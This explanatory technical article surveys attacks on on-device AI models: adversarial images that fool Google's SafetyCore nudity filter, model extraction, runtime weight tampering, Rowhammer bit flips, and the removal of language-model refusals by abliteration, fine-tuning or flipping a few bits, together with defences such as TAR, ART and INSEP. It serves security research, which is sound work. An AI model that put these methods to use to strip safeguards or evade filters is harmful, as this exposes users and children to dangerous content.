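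Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine of Skyld AI, a company in Rennes, France, examined SafetyCore on a Pixel 6 and found the detector, unencrypted and in a standard format, among the files that the service had downloaded. The detector is an image classifier that produces four numbers between 0 and 1. Some of these numbers were above 0.5 for explicit pictures, while all were below 0.5 for harmless ones.

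The phone version of the model did not support gradients, partly because its weights were whole numbers. Compression had rounded them to eight bits, but this hides very little, because the file also contains the values needed to convert them back. For a stored number q, the original weight is approximately

w ≈ s × (q − z)

where s is the size of one rounding step and z is the stored number that stands for zero. If s is 0.02 and z is 10, a weight of 0.137 becomes 17 in the file, and the formula turns it back into 0.14. The team rebuilt the detector with such restored weights and saw no significant difference from the original.

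They then altered three harmless pictures and sent them to an Android phone, where Google Messages blurred all three. Guyomard and colleagues state that the same method makes the detector accept explicit pictures as harmless, but for ethical reasons they do not show an example. They conclude that an attacker can fully bypass the filter with any picture. Their published evidence is narrower, because they give no success rate and prepared their pictures under favourable conditions. Messaging apps often shrink and compress photos, which can destroy part of the alteration. But the alteration is calculated the same way in both cases, so there is little reason to expect evasion to be much harder than false blurring.

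In another attack, the team tried to use the detector's gradients to reconstruct the kind of pictures that Google had trained it on, but the process soon broke down. They suspect it failed because the pictures in each category were too varied. This is mildly reassuring for anyone whose photo was in the training data, although a single failed attempt is weak evidence.

Google does not appear to have responded publicly to the study. The Hacker News' *Google Confirms Android SafetyCore Enables AI-Powered On-Device Content Classification* (2025) reports a statement Google made about SafetyCore a few months earlier, but that statement addressed privacy concerns. Google also admits on a help page that the warnings feature "isn't perfect" and may miss nudity or flag pictures that contain none, though it is describing ordinary mistakes rather than errors someone has caused on purpose.

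Google can replace the detector with a new version, and adversarial examples made for the old one may then stop working. But an attacker can obtain the new version in the same way. Training the detector to recognize known adversarial examples does not solve the problem, because an attacker can keep generating new ones.

### Senders and owners as attackers

An attacker would have difficulty controlling the photo that a patient gives the skin app, because the patient takes it on their own phone. People who receive messages lack this protection because the attacker supplies the picture. Someone who wants to send a child an explicit picture could prepare it in advance with a copy of the detector, and the child would then see it without blurring or a warning.

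Wrongly blurring a harmless picture is mostly a nuisance, since SafetyCore does not report its results to anyone. If a filter alerted parents or the police, an attacker could send a harmless-looking picture to cast suspicion on the recipient.

The phone's owner currently has little reason to evade the detector, because an adult can leave the warnings off and a child can tap past them. A compulsory block would create a reason. In September 2026, the UK government's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026) announced legislation to stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images, with protections on devices as well as platforms. A teenager who wanted to get around such a block would have the filter's model on their own phone. Few teenagers could calculate an adversarial example, but one skilled person could write a program that does it for all of them. Editing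 or replacing the model might be even easier on phones that allow it.

### Attacks on other apps

Researchers could not always calculate gradients for phone models, so the first attacks used similar public models instead. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, collected 267 models from 62,822 Android apps. Developers had made many of these by transfer learning, retraining only the last layers of a public model for a new task. The team calculated adversarial examples on the public originals and tried them on ten apps. The examples fooled all ten, but only 23 percent of the altered pictures worked as intended.

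Huang and Chen (2022), in *Smart App Attack*, built closer stand-ins. They retrained the public original to distinguish the category they wanted to attack from everything else, leaving unchanged the same layers that the app's developer had. In their experiments, this more than doubled the success rate of the earlier attack. Their attack worked on 38 of 53 apps that used transfer learning (71.7 percent), including apps that recognize skin cancer and traffic signs.

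*Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduced REOM, a tool that removed attackers' need for a stand-in model. The team took 244 models from Google Play apps, all in a format that allows only inference. Existing conversion programs restored 16 of them to a form that supports gradients. REOM corrects the incompatibilities that stopped the other conversions, and it restored 92.6 percent of the models. Most of the restored models gave almost exactly the same outputs as the originals.

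REOM raised the attack success rate from 10.23 percent with stand-in models to 89.03 percent, with changes to the pictures that were a hundred times smaller. The improvement is a good measure of how much an attacker gains from having the actual model. A developer who tests an app only with black-box attacks may therefore greatly underestimate the risk.

Huang and colleagues describe in their survey a tool called TIM, which also rebuilds the code that prepares a model's inputs and interprets its outputs, so that researchers can test the model as the app uses it. Another tool, DeMistify, extracts models from apps automatically and got 82.73 percent of them to run, according to *NeuroDeX* (2025), a paper on recovering models that developers have compiled into machine code.

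In *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested defences against an attacker who owns one device and targets other devices that run the same model. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, stopped none of the attacks, because the attacker could calculate new examples against the hardened model. A defence that randomly varies the model's calculations stopped at most 5.19 percent of attacks, and less than 1 percent when the attacker had ten attempts.

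The team's own defence, VeilNN, gives every user a slightly different model. Adversarial examples from one device failed on the others only 49.19 percent of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by about 3.3 percent. The protection also depends on the vendor keeping the original model secret, since attacks calculated on the original succeeded 80 percent of the time. For a large model, creating and updating a separate file for every user would be expensive.

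### Encryption and obfuscation

Vendors can try to prevent attackers from obtaining a usable copy, but many have not. *NeuroDeX* cites a 2021 study by Sun and colleagues, who found that 41 percent of apps with machine learning did not protect their models. The researchers could still extract the models from 66 percent of the apps that did.

Encryption protects a model in storage, for instance from someone who unpacks the app. A person with full control of the phone can still read the decrypted model from memory, so encrypting SafetyCore's detector would probably have delayed the researchers without stopping them.

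Obfuscation means rewriting a model so that it gives the same results but is hard to understand. A typical obfuscation program gives the operations meaningless names, moves the weights out of the model file and adds operations that have no effect. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (*DynaMO*, 2024) showed that this does not protect a model from someone who observes it while it runs. Their analysis tool recovered 98.76 percent of the weights from ten obfuscated models, taking 5 to 20 minutes per model.

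They then developed DynaMO, which also disguises the numbers that the phone calculates with. In the simplest case, it multiplies the weights W₁ of one operation by a random number a and divides the weights W₂ of a later operation by the same number:

(W₂ / a) × (a × W₁ × x) = W₂ × W₁ × x

The final result is unchanged, but an observer sees the wrong weights in both operations and a wrong value between them. The table shows the averages for the ten models.

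| | No obfuscation | Earlier obfuscation | DynaMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights the tool recovered** | – | 98.76% | 52.52% |
| **Operations the tool identified** | – | 98.39% | 57.60% |
| **Memory use** | 58.4 MB | 72.8 MB | 74.8 MB |
| **Time for 1,000 inputs on a phone** | 73.9 s | 74.3 s | 74.8 s |

A model with DynaMO needs 28.1 percent more memory than an unprotected one, but DynaMO adds little memory itself, because most of the increase comes from the earlier obfuscation it builds on. The strength of its protection is less certain, because the team designed their analysis tool for the earlier methods. An attacker who knows how DynaMO works might recover more.

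The share of recovered weights is also a better measure of protection against theft than against adversarial examples. The disguised model gives the same results as the original, so a complete copy of it would have the same gradient for every picture, even if none of its weights matched the original's. DynaMO can hinder this attack only by making a complete copy harder to assemble. The lower rate of identified operations suggests that it does, but the team did not measure how well adversarial examples work against the disguised model.

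Disguising the weights of language models has proved difficult too. Some designs run most of the computation on the graphics chip with disguised weights, then correct the results in hardware that the owner cannot read. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, found a weakness in several published designs that reorder the columns of a weight table, rescale them or add certain kinds of noise. Doubling a column (3, 4), for example, gives (6, 8), which points in the same direction. If the vendor started from a public model, an attacker can compare directions to match each disguised column to its public counterpart.

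The team used this to build close substitutes for the protected models. They also propose a stronger disguise, which on average reduced the substitutes to the quality an attacker could get from the model's answers alone. They tested it only against their existing attack and do not claim that it is secure in general.

### Why a working model reveals itself

All these methods must preserve the model's results. Huang and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of obfuscation, because whatever a vendor hides in the file has to be reassembled when the model runs, and an observer can learn from that. The phone may calculate with disguised numbers, but together they must still produce the right answer.

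Even if hardware hid every weight, an attacker could still see the model's answers. Suppose a filter multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and displays the total. For a black picture, in which every number is 0, the total is the constant. Changing one number to 1 adds that number's weight to the total. An attacker could therefore learn the entire filter with 150,529 pictures. At 20 milliseconds per picture, this would take about 50 minutes on the attacker's own phone.

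Real models have many layers, and their weights are harder to recover. An app that shows only whether it blurred a picture also reveals less than one that shows exact scores. But an attacker can collect many answers and train a substitute model on them. In one study that Tsiatsikas and colleagues reviewed, adversarial examples from such substitutes fooled ten real apps 66.60 percent of the time on average, without access to the apps' weights. A server could slow this down by limiting queries, but on a phone the attacker may be able to remove the limit.

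### Privacy and secrecy

Google could keep its detector secret by running it on a server, but then people's private pictures would have to leave their phones. Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore* states that the service classifies content only when an app requests it, and sends neither the content nor the results to Google's servers. A detector on a server would also need the pictures unencrypted, which is incompatible with end-to-end encryption, where only the sender and recipient can read a message.

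Filtering on the device raises privacy concerns. Critics of client-side scanning, in which software on the device searches a user's content, fear that governments could force companies to look for more than they originally agreed to. According to The Hacker News, the developers of GrapheneOS, a separate operating system based on Android, say that SafetyCore does not do this kind of scanning and mainly provides models for other apps to use. The British plan has revived the argument. Child safety groups support the plan, while privacy experts warn of scanning, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*.

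One advantage of this loss of secrecy is that researchers can obtain the detector and test which pictures it reacts to and whether an update has widened its scope. If the model ran on a server, the public would have to rely much more on the company's word.

Filtering on the device seems the better choice for voluntary warnings, because it keeps all users' pictures private, even though some senders may evade the detector. The case for a compulsory block is weaker, because the people most motivated to defeat the filter would have a copy of it on their own phones.

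## Changing a model while it is running

To run a model, the runtime copies the weights from disk into working memory, often the memory of the graphics chip (GPU), and may use that copy for hours or days. If someone changes the copy after the app has checked the file, the model gives different answers even though the file still matches the vendor's original. Eclypsium, a company that sells security products for hardware and firmware, calls this an "integrity gap", according to International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026).

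A change made to a model in memory disappears when the app reloads the model. The attacker then has to make the change again, but an investigator who examines the device later may find only an unaltered model file.

### Memory-safety flaws in llama.cpp

The runtime itself can give an attacker access to this memory. Many desktop programs use llama.cpp, a free runtime, for language models in the GGUF format. In *DEF CON 34*, Underhill (2026) reports that researchers at the August 2026 hacker conference DEF CON presented ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, including critical memory-safety flaws.

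A memory-safety flaw lets a program read or write outside the memory it has reserved. Suppose a list in a model file is labeled as having 1,000 entries but actually has 5,000. The runtime should reject the file, but a flawed one reserves room for 1,000 entries, copies all 5,000 and overwrites whatever came next in memory. Often the program just crashes. In the worst case, the extra data changes which instructions the program runs next, and the attacker's code takes control. A flaw in how the program reads memory can instead expose nearby data, such as part of another conversation.

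Code that takes over in this way has the same permissions as the app that runs the model. It can rewrite the weights in memory, alter the model's replies, or copy the user's documents without touching the model.

To exploit a flaw of this kind, an attacker generally has to get malformed data to the runtime. A distributor can put the data in a model file that people download. If the runtime accepts requests from other computers, someone on the network may be able to send the data directly. Device owners gain little from such an attack, because they already control the runtime.

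Such flaws make downloaded models more dangerous. The malware that Hua hid among a model's weights needed separate code to extract and start it, but a file that exploits a flaw in the runtime may not. Many apps include their own copy of llama.cpp, so even after its developers fix a flaw, users have to wait for each app's developer to update that copy.

### Control of the operating system, drivers or firmware

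An attacker who already controls enough of the computer doesn't need a flaw in the runtime to change a running model. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced a demonstration of this with the chipmaker Nvidia. CNN covered the study in Lyngaas's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (2026).

*AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*, a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), describes an attack in which researchers altered weights in a running model. In one test, this raised the model's estimate of the probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, the model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking care at once. According to the report, the attack takes less than a minute and the user notices nothing.

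The attacker must control a component with extensive rights. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) names the host computer as the easiest target, including its operating system, kernel (the core of the operating system) and graphics drivers. Firmware, the software built into chips and circuit boards, is another target. Geller also quotes a description of a subtler attack, which makes a model that writes software slightly more likely to weaken a security check or choose an unsafe component. Programmers would probably take this for an ordinary mistake.

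According to 何, Nvidia replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong protections on memory access block this route. Eclypsium considers other manufacturers' hardware vulnerable too. The two positions are partly compatible. Access protections can stop a component that doesn't need the model's memory from reaching it, but a kernel normally has wide access and can misuse it unless the hardware also isolates the model from the kernel. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject, although two independent hardware security experts endorsed its findings. The study examines what can happen once a component is compromised, which an attacker would still have to achieve first.

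On a personal device, an intruder with administrator rights could change a model in the same way. So could an owner with full control of the device, who can normally write to the model's memory as well as read it. Editing the model file is usually simpler and lasts longer, so changing the model in memory makes most sense where something checks the file.

### How memory cells lose their bits

Rowhammer is an attack that changes data in memory that the attacker has no permission to write to. Working memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every cell many times a second. The cells lie in rows, and reading from one row slightly disturbs the charge in the rows beside it. If a program reads from a row often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row can flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

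Newer memory is more sensitive to this. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites measurements in which the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3, an older type of PC memory, to 4,800 in LPDDR4, a type common in phones. Manufacturers have added circuits that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that these circuits miss.

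The damage depends on which bit flips. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, which works like scientific notation. One bit s gives the sign, five bits give an exponent e, and ten bits give a fraction f:

weight = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

For a weight of 0.75, s is 0, e is 14 and f is 512. The table shows what happens when a single bit of this weight flips.

| Flipped bit | New weight |
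|---|---|
| **None** | 0.75 |
| **Lowest fraction bit** | 0.7505 |
| **Highest fraction bit** | 0.5 |
| **Sign bit** | −0.75 |
| **Lowest exponent bit** | 1.5 |
| **Highest exponent bit** | 49,152 |

If a weight of 0.75 multiplies an input of 0.5, it normally adds 0.375 to a total. After a flip in the highest exponent bit, it adds 24,576, and the other terms hardly affect the total. Most weights in a model lie between −1 and 1, and the same flip multiplies nearly all of these by 65,536.

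Compressing the weights to eight-bit whole numbers limits the damage a flipped bit can do. If one rounding step is 0.01, the file stores a weight of 0.75 as 75. Flipping the most significant bit changes 75 to −53, so the weight becomes −0.53. That is a considerable error, but the new weight is no larger than many others in the model.

### GPUHammer

Until 2025, researchers had studied Rowhammer mainly on the memory of ordinary processors. GPUHammer was the first such attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. Lin and colleagues tested an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, and produced eight bit flips in the four sections of memory they attacked.

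In five well-known image classifiers, flipping the highest exponent bit of a single weight reduced accuracy by 56 to 80 percent. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 80 to 0.1 percent, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. This is crude sabotage because people soon notice a classifier that is almost always wrong.

The attacker needs only an ordinary user's rights, but must run a program on the same graphics card as the victim's model, and the program's data must be in the same section of memory as the model's. The team also assumed that the card's error correction was off. Nvidia responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn it on.

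### Undoing safety training with a few bits

Bit flips can also change a specific behavior rather than ruin the whole model. In *PrisonBreak*, a study by Coalson and colleagues, fewer than 25 flips made several language models comply with harmful requests that they had been trained to refuse. The requests needed no special wording, and the attack aimed to keep the models useful for other tasks. Twenty-five bits are a tiny fraction of the roughly 128 billion in a model with eight billion 16-bit weights.

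Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2025), in *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks*, tested whether compressing a model prevents it from being jailbroken by flipping bits in its weights. They used three models with about three to eight billion weights, searched for the most effective bits and flipped them in software. With at most 25 changes, the attack succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on 16-bit models, less than 50 percent on models compressed to eight-bit whole numbers, and less than 20 percent on models compressed to eight-bit floating-point numbers.

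Compression therefore makes the attack harder without preventing it. With up to 150 bit flips, the success rate became high against models that store their weights as eight-bit or four-bit whole numbers, but stayed below 65 percent against eight-bit floating-point models. The team flipped bits only in the weights, but many compressed formats also store the size of each rounding step as a floating-point number, and flipping an exponent bit in that number would rescale a whole group of weights at once.

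Compressing a model after the attack doesn't repair it either. When the team altered a 16-bit model and then compressed it to eight bits, the attack's success rate changed by less than 5 percent. Compressing to four bits reduced the rate by 35 percent on average.

Rowhammer works only on memory cells that happen to be weak, so besides choosing the right bits, an attacker must arrange for each one to be stored in such a cell. GPUHammer produced only eight flips, which left very few cells to choose from. Someone who can write to the model's file doesn't need weak cells and can remove refusals by editing as many weights as necessary.

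### GPUThor and error-correcting memory

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) ended the shortage of usable flips by disturbing the memory of graphics cards much more intensely. On the RTX A6000, the attack produced 114,488 flips per gigabyte, or about one bit in 75,000, compared with 16 per gigabyte for GPUHammer and 758 for the most productive attack in between. On three related cards, the RTX A4000, A4500 and A5000, it produced between about 73,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte.

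The team used these flips to take full control of the computer, starting from a program without special rights, rather than to alter a model. With error correction off, the attack took about a minute on each card, compared with 21.9 hours on the A6000 using GPUHammer's method. An attacker with full control can rewrite all the weights directly instead of changing them one flip at a time.

Nvidia recommended error-correcting memory (ECC) as the defence. The card stores one extra byte of check bits for every 16 bytes of data, which lets it correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can produce the same check result as a single flip somewhere else. The card then flips a fourth bit, which was correct, and reports success.

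Lin and colleagues switched ECC on and attacked four sections of the A6000's memory. They caused 94 errors that the card detected but could not correct, and one that it miscorrected without detecting the mistake. A detected error forces the card to shut down, so an attacker can crash it about once an hour. But the shutdown comes up to ten milliseconds late, which gave the team enough time to take control of the computer if a common protection against memory access by devices was off. The miscorrected error gave them control even with that protection on.

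The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* states that this worked on all four cards with ECC turned on. The paper demonstrates it only on the A6000, because the other three cards were in a cloud service that did not let the team turn on ECC. Nvidia issued a security notice on August 21, 2026, and the researchers scheduled their code release for November 15.

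ECC still helps, because it lengthened the attack on the A6000 from about a minute to about four days, most of which the team spent looking for suitable errors. ECC takes up 6.25 percent of the memory, or 3 gigabytes on the A6000, and slows programs by up to 10 percent. Many consumer graphics cards don't offer it.

An administrator can also watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand and does not show miscorrections. Lin and colleagues favour stronger correction codes and memory that counts how often a program uses each row, both of which depend largely on hardware makers.

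### Personal devices and shared servers

| Attack | Hardware in the tests | What the attacker needs | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Eclypsium's demonstration** | Nvidia platform | Control of the operating system, a driver, firmware or a similar component | Altered forecasts and medical advice |
| **GPUHammer** | RTX A6000 with ECC off | An ordinary program on a graphics card that the victim also uses | Ruined image classifiers |
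| **Flips against refusals, by Zahran and colleagues** | None, since the team flipped bits in software | A way to flip specific bits | Compliance with harmful requests |
| **GPUThor** | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, with ECC on only for the A6000 | An ordinary program on the graphics card | Crashes and full control of the computer |

Shared servers are more likely targets of bit flips, where an attacker can rent time on the same graphics card as other customers but has no access to their files. The University of Toronto says that GPUHammer mainly endangers people who manage cloud services, not individual users at home or in offices.

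On a personal device, the attacker first has to get a program onto the machine. If the program has the user's own permissions, it can often change the model more easily than with Rowhammer, for example by editing the Gemini Nano file in the Chrome profile folder. Rowhammer becomes useful when the program has too few rights to do that. GPUThor showed that such a program can take over a single-user workstation, after which it can easily change even a model in a protected folder. An attacker with that much control may well be more interested in passwords than in the model.

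The hardware also limits the danger. GPUThor produced no bit flips on the cards the team tested with HBM, GDDR6X or newer GDDR6 memory. But the evidence on newer cards is mixed. TechSpot reports that researchers at UNC Chapel Hill and Georgia Tech took control of Linux computers with Nvidia cards from the Ampere generation, which GPUThor also targeted, and from the later Ada Lovelace generation. Phones are also vulnerable in principle, since earlier researchers flipped bits in LPDDR memory using the graphics unit built into an ARM processor, the kind most phones have. But none of the experiments in the table altered a model on a phone.

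### Checking the weights in memory

Software can also check a model while it is in memory. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) does this by running a fixed test text through a language model. Before the model goes into use, the program stores the numbers that the last layer produces for this text. After each user's request, it repeats the calculation before delivering the reply. The same weights and text should always give exactly the same numbers, so any difference indicates a fault.

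The team flipped 500,000 single bits at random in each of ten models. The results for the three-billion-weight Llama 3.2 in eight-bit floating-point format show that a longer test text catches more of these flips but takes more time.

| Length of test text in words or word fragments | Single flips detected | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 8.05% | 0.5% |
| **10** | 68.4% | 0.5% |
| **40** | 88.2% | 0.7% |
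| **200** | 97.1% | 2.2% |
| **1,000** | 99.2% | 8.9% |

With a text of 200 words or word fragments, detection ranged from 91.1 to 99.8 percent across the ten models, and the check added 1 to 7.7 percent to computing time. The average matches the paper's headline figure of more than 94 percent, but five models fell below that figure. Most of the missed flips were in low-order bits and did not meaningfully affect the quality of the model's text. LM-Fix detected nearly all cases with several flips, and it detected every tested variant of the Coalson and Zahran teams' two attacks on refusals.

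The stored result takes up less than a kilobyte. With extra memory equal to 1.9 to 5 percent of the model's, LM-Fix can also recalculate the original values of up to 50 damaged weights per layer, which is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. These measurements come from a server with a powerful graphics card, so the delay on a phone could be quite different.

Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that a device could save time by checking only every few minutes, partly because GPUHammer needed about 30 hours per section of memory to produce a useful bit flip. GPUThor weakens this argument because it found useful flips in less than a minute with ECC off.

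A deliberate change could also be harder to detect than a random one. If an altered weight has an effect only when a trigger appears, a test text without the trigger still gives the correct result. The team didn't test attacks designed to evade the check in this way. Keeping the test text secret, or changing it regularly, would make evasion harder for an attacker who can't read the checking program's memory. But an intruder or owner who controls the operating system can read that memory, replace the stored result or turn off the check.

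## Why refusals can be removed from a local language model, and attempts to prevent it

A PC owner who wants a language model without refusals can try out changes to its weights as often as they like. A cloud vendor can screen requests and replies, look for suspicious patterns of use and close accounts, but these measures don't work on a copy on someone else's computer.

Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who runs a model on a network with no outside connection. The analyst first asks for a summary of public reporting on an accident at a chemical plant, then asks how to cause one, supposedly for a training exercise. Unless the agency has added its own filter, only the model's training can prevent it from answering.

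Most of the evidence on refusal removal comes from open-weight models, whose vendors publish the weights for anyone to download. This evidence largely applies to other on-device models once someone has recovered a complete copy.

### Refusals and knowledge

A language model gains most of its knowledge in a first round of training on enormous amounts of text. The vendor then trains it on a much smaller set of examples, some of which show it refusing dangerous requests. This second round teaches the model to refuse but leaves its knowledge in place, so someone who removes the refusals doesn't have to teach the model anything.

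Further training can gradually remove a model's tendency to refuse, even by accident, because training on harmless examples sometimes weakens it. Editing the weights directly, which hobbyists call abliteration, can have the same effect without any training, and so can flipping a few bits in a running model.

Direct edits work because refusal is fairly easy to isolate inside many models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) describes earlier research on 13 chat models, which found that one pattern in the numbers passed between a model's layers largely controlled whether the model refused. Suppressing this pattern stops most refusals and leaves most other behaviour intact. Researchers still disagree about whether a single pattern fully explains refusal. Young also compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that the newer models were not consistently better at resisting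 removal.

Few people need to remove a model's refusals themselves, because others share copies that are already altered. In the 2025 talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Stephen Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that users had altered to have no safeguards. Russinovich (2026) reports in *Fool's Gold* that such copies appear within days of nearly every popular model's release.

### Tamper-resistant training

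Early defences were designed for attackers who train the model further, and aimed to make that training fail. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), published in 2025, is a training method that repeatedly simulates an attacker training the model to comply with harmful requests, and measures how readily the altered version complies. After each simulation, it adjusts the original weights so that the next altered version refuses more often.

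SEAM, also from 2025, arranges a model's weights so that an attacker who trains it to give harmful replies also makes its ordinary replies worse. Training normally moves each weight in the direction that reduces the model's errors. If raising a certain weight would help the model answer harmful requests, for instance, raising it should also garble its answers about cooking or history.

Researchers soon got past both defences with small changes to the attacker's training. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, then showed that an attacker doesn't have to train the model. They tried editing the weights directly and manipulating the text that the model continues, both well-known attacks. Manipulating the text had only a modest effect on larger models. The table shows how often an eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 complied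 with requests from three collections of harmful prompts, before and after the weight edit.

| | No defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| **BeaverTails** | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| **AdvBench** | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| **HarmBench** | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |
| **General knowledge test, before the edit** | 68.0% | 63.0% | 47.4% |

The team counted a request as successful if any of 96 versions of the edit worked on it, which overstates how often a single altered model would succeed. Ten versions chosen in advance still achieved 85 percent of that success rate on average.

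SEAM made almost no difference on two of the three collections. Only harmful learning sets off its trap, and a direct edit involves no learning. TAR seems to do better, but the protected model lost more than 20 points on a four-choice knowledge test, where guessing alone would score 25 percent. Its advantage may also be unreliable. In a later comparison with the same model and the BeaverTails prompts, Kuo and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 83 percent against TAR, compared with 26 percent in the earlier test.

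They also developed a defence of their own, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which trains the model against simulated direct edits, much as TAR trains it against simulated further training. In that later comparison, ART reduced the success rate of direct edits from 99 to 65 percent, but further training still worked 77 percent of the time. Combining ART with TAR brought the rates to 67 percent for direct edits and 43 percent for further training, so an attacker who could choose the method would still succeed about two times in three.

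### Refusal aliases

An attacker who edits the weights directly first has to find the refusal signal, so several defences from the second half of 2026 try to hide it. AMRA, the method in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026), edits the weights that produce the signal so that they produce small random patterns, called aliases, instead. It then adjusts the later weights that respond to the signal so that they react to the aliases as they did to the original. If this works perfectly, the model behaves as before but no longer produces the pattern an attacker expects.

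Truong tested AMRA against one standard weight edit and let the attacker search for the signal again in the protected model. In the table, a higher refusal score means a stronger tendency to refuse.

| | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal score of the original model** | 10.03 | 7.12 |
| **After the edit, without aliases** | 5.69 | −16.01 |
| **After the edit, with aliases** | 7.85 | −1.31 |
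| **Maths test, without → with aliases** | 70.2% → 68.8% | 56.2% → 33.6% |
| **Knowledge test, without → with aliases** | 69.1% → 68.8% | 74.1% → 69.3% |

The aliases raised the score after the edit by 2.16 points on Llama and by 14.70 on Gemma, but the edit had also lowered Gemma's score far more. AMRA restored about half of the lost score on Llama and nearly two thirds on Gemma, whose score remained negative. Gemma also lost two fifths of its score on the maths test, a loss that few vendors would accept.

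AMRA doesn't help if the unprotected model is already public, because an attacker can edit that version instead. A vendor therefore has to apply AMRA before the first release.

### Decoy directions

*Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a method, DDO, that leaves the refusal signal in place and adds a stronger decoy signal. DDO modifies a few of the model's least influential neurons, the small units that make up each layer, so that they produce a much larger signal in an unrelated pattern when the refusal signal appears. An attacker who looks for what changes when the model receives a harmful request then finds mostly the decoy and removes that.

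The team proved a limit on how closely the attacker's estimate can match the real signal. For a single estimate it is

overlap ≤ (strength of the refusal signal in the estimate) / (total strength of the estimate)

An overlap of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the two have nothing in common. If the decoy makes the whole estimate ten times as strong as the part that comes from refusal, the overlap is at most 0.1.

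On Llama-3-8B, DDO reduced the success rate of a standard edit from 85.1 to 1.8 percent. It kept the rate below 10 percent on all six model families in the main comparison. Against an automated tool that tries many edits and keeps the best, DDO reduced the success rate from 88.7 to 18 percent. The model's score on a knowledge test fell by 1.3 points. DDO takes about two minutes to run on a server's graphics card, whereas defences that retrain the model take 1 to 15 hours. The decoys have to be calculated, because randomly chosen ones left the attack with a success rate of 72.3 percent.

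These results come from attackers who do not account for the decoys. Muhamed and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about them and, after each edit, searches for any remaining refusal signal. The proof does not cover repeated searches, and this attacker succeeded up to 65 percent of the time. Three earlier defences that retrain the model had similar attack success rates in the same test, at 58, 60 and 75 percent.

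### Why the tester must know the defence

Muhamed and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The rule suits local models particularly well because researchers publish their defences, often with code, and the attacker has the protected weights.

When a fixed attack fails against a protected model, this mainly shows that the attack doesn't fit the new model. Russinovich therefore tested *Fool's Gold* more strictly, by working out a new edit for each protected model. If the edit failed to remove the refusals, Russinovich looked for a stronger one instead of counting the failure as a success for the defence.

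An attacker who knows how a model is defended can also switch to a different kind of attack. An attacker who knows that SEAM defends against further training will edit the model directly, and one who meets a defence against direct edits may go back to training, which Muhamed and colleagues did not test.

### Making harmful and harmless requests look alike

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, from the bank JPMorgan Chase, try to leave the attacker with no clear signal to find. In an ordinary model, harmful requests produce high readings of the refusal signal and harmless ones low readings. The team measures how well the readings separate the two groups:

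separability = (difference between the two averages)² / (sum of the two variances)

The variance measures how spread out the readings in a group are. If harmful requests average 8, harmless ones average 2 and both variances are 1, the separability is 36 / 2 = 18. If the averages move to 5.5 and 4.5, it falls to 0.5, and the two groups largely overlap. Scaling down all the model's internal numbers doesn't lower the separability. Halving every reading in the first example would reduce the averages to 4 and 1 and the variances to 0.25, which again gives 18.

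INSEP trains an adapter to reduce this separability. Each training step focuses on the requests that are still easiest to tell apart. Other parts of the training preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests. The model must therefore learn to base its refusals on something the usual measurement doesn't capture.

The team compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models with between 1 and 14 billion weights, a range that includes models small enough for phones. They used four kinds of weight edit and one attack that leaves the weights alone. They also checked whether the protected models still gave sensible answers, because a model that produces gibberish gets an excellent harm score. The overall score is

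(1 − average harm) × (worst of three measures of answer quality) × (share of knowledge retained)

The three measures are how many answers are coherent, how many address the question, and how many harmless requests the model accepts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The best possible overall score is 1.

| | Average harm | Worst quality measure | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No defence** | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
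| **ART** | 0.35 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| **Refusal aliases (AMRA)** | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| **INSEP** | 0.08 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

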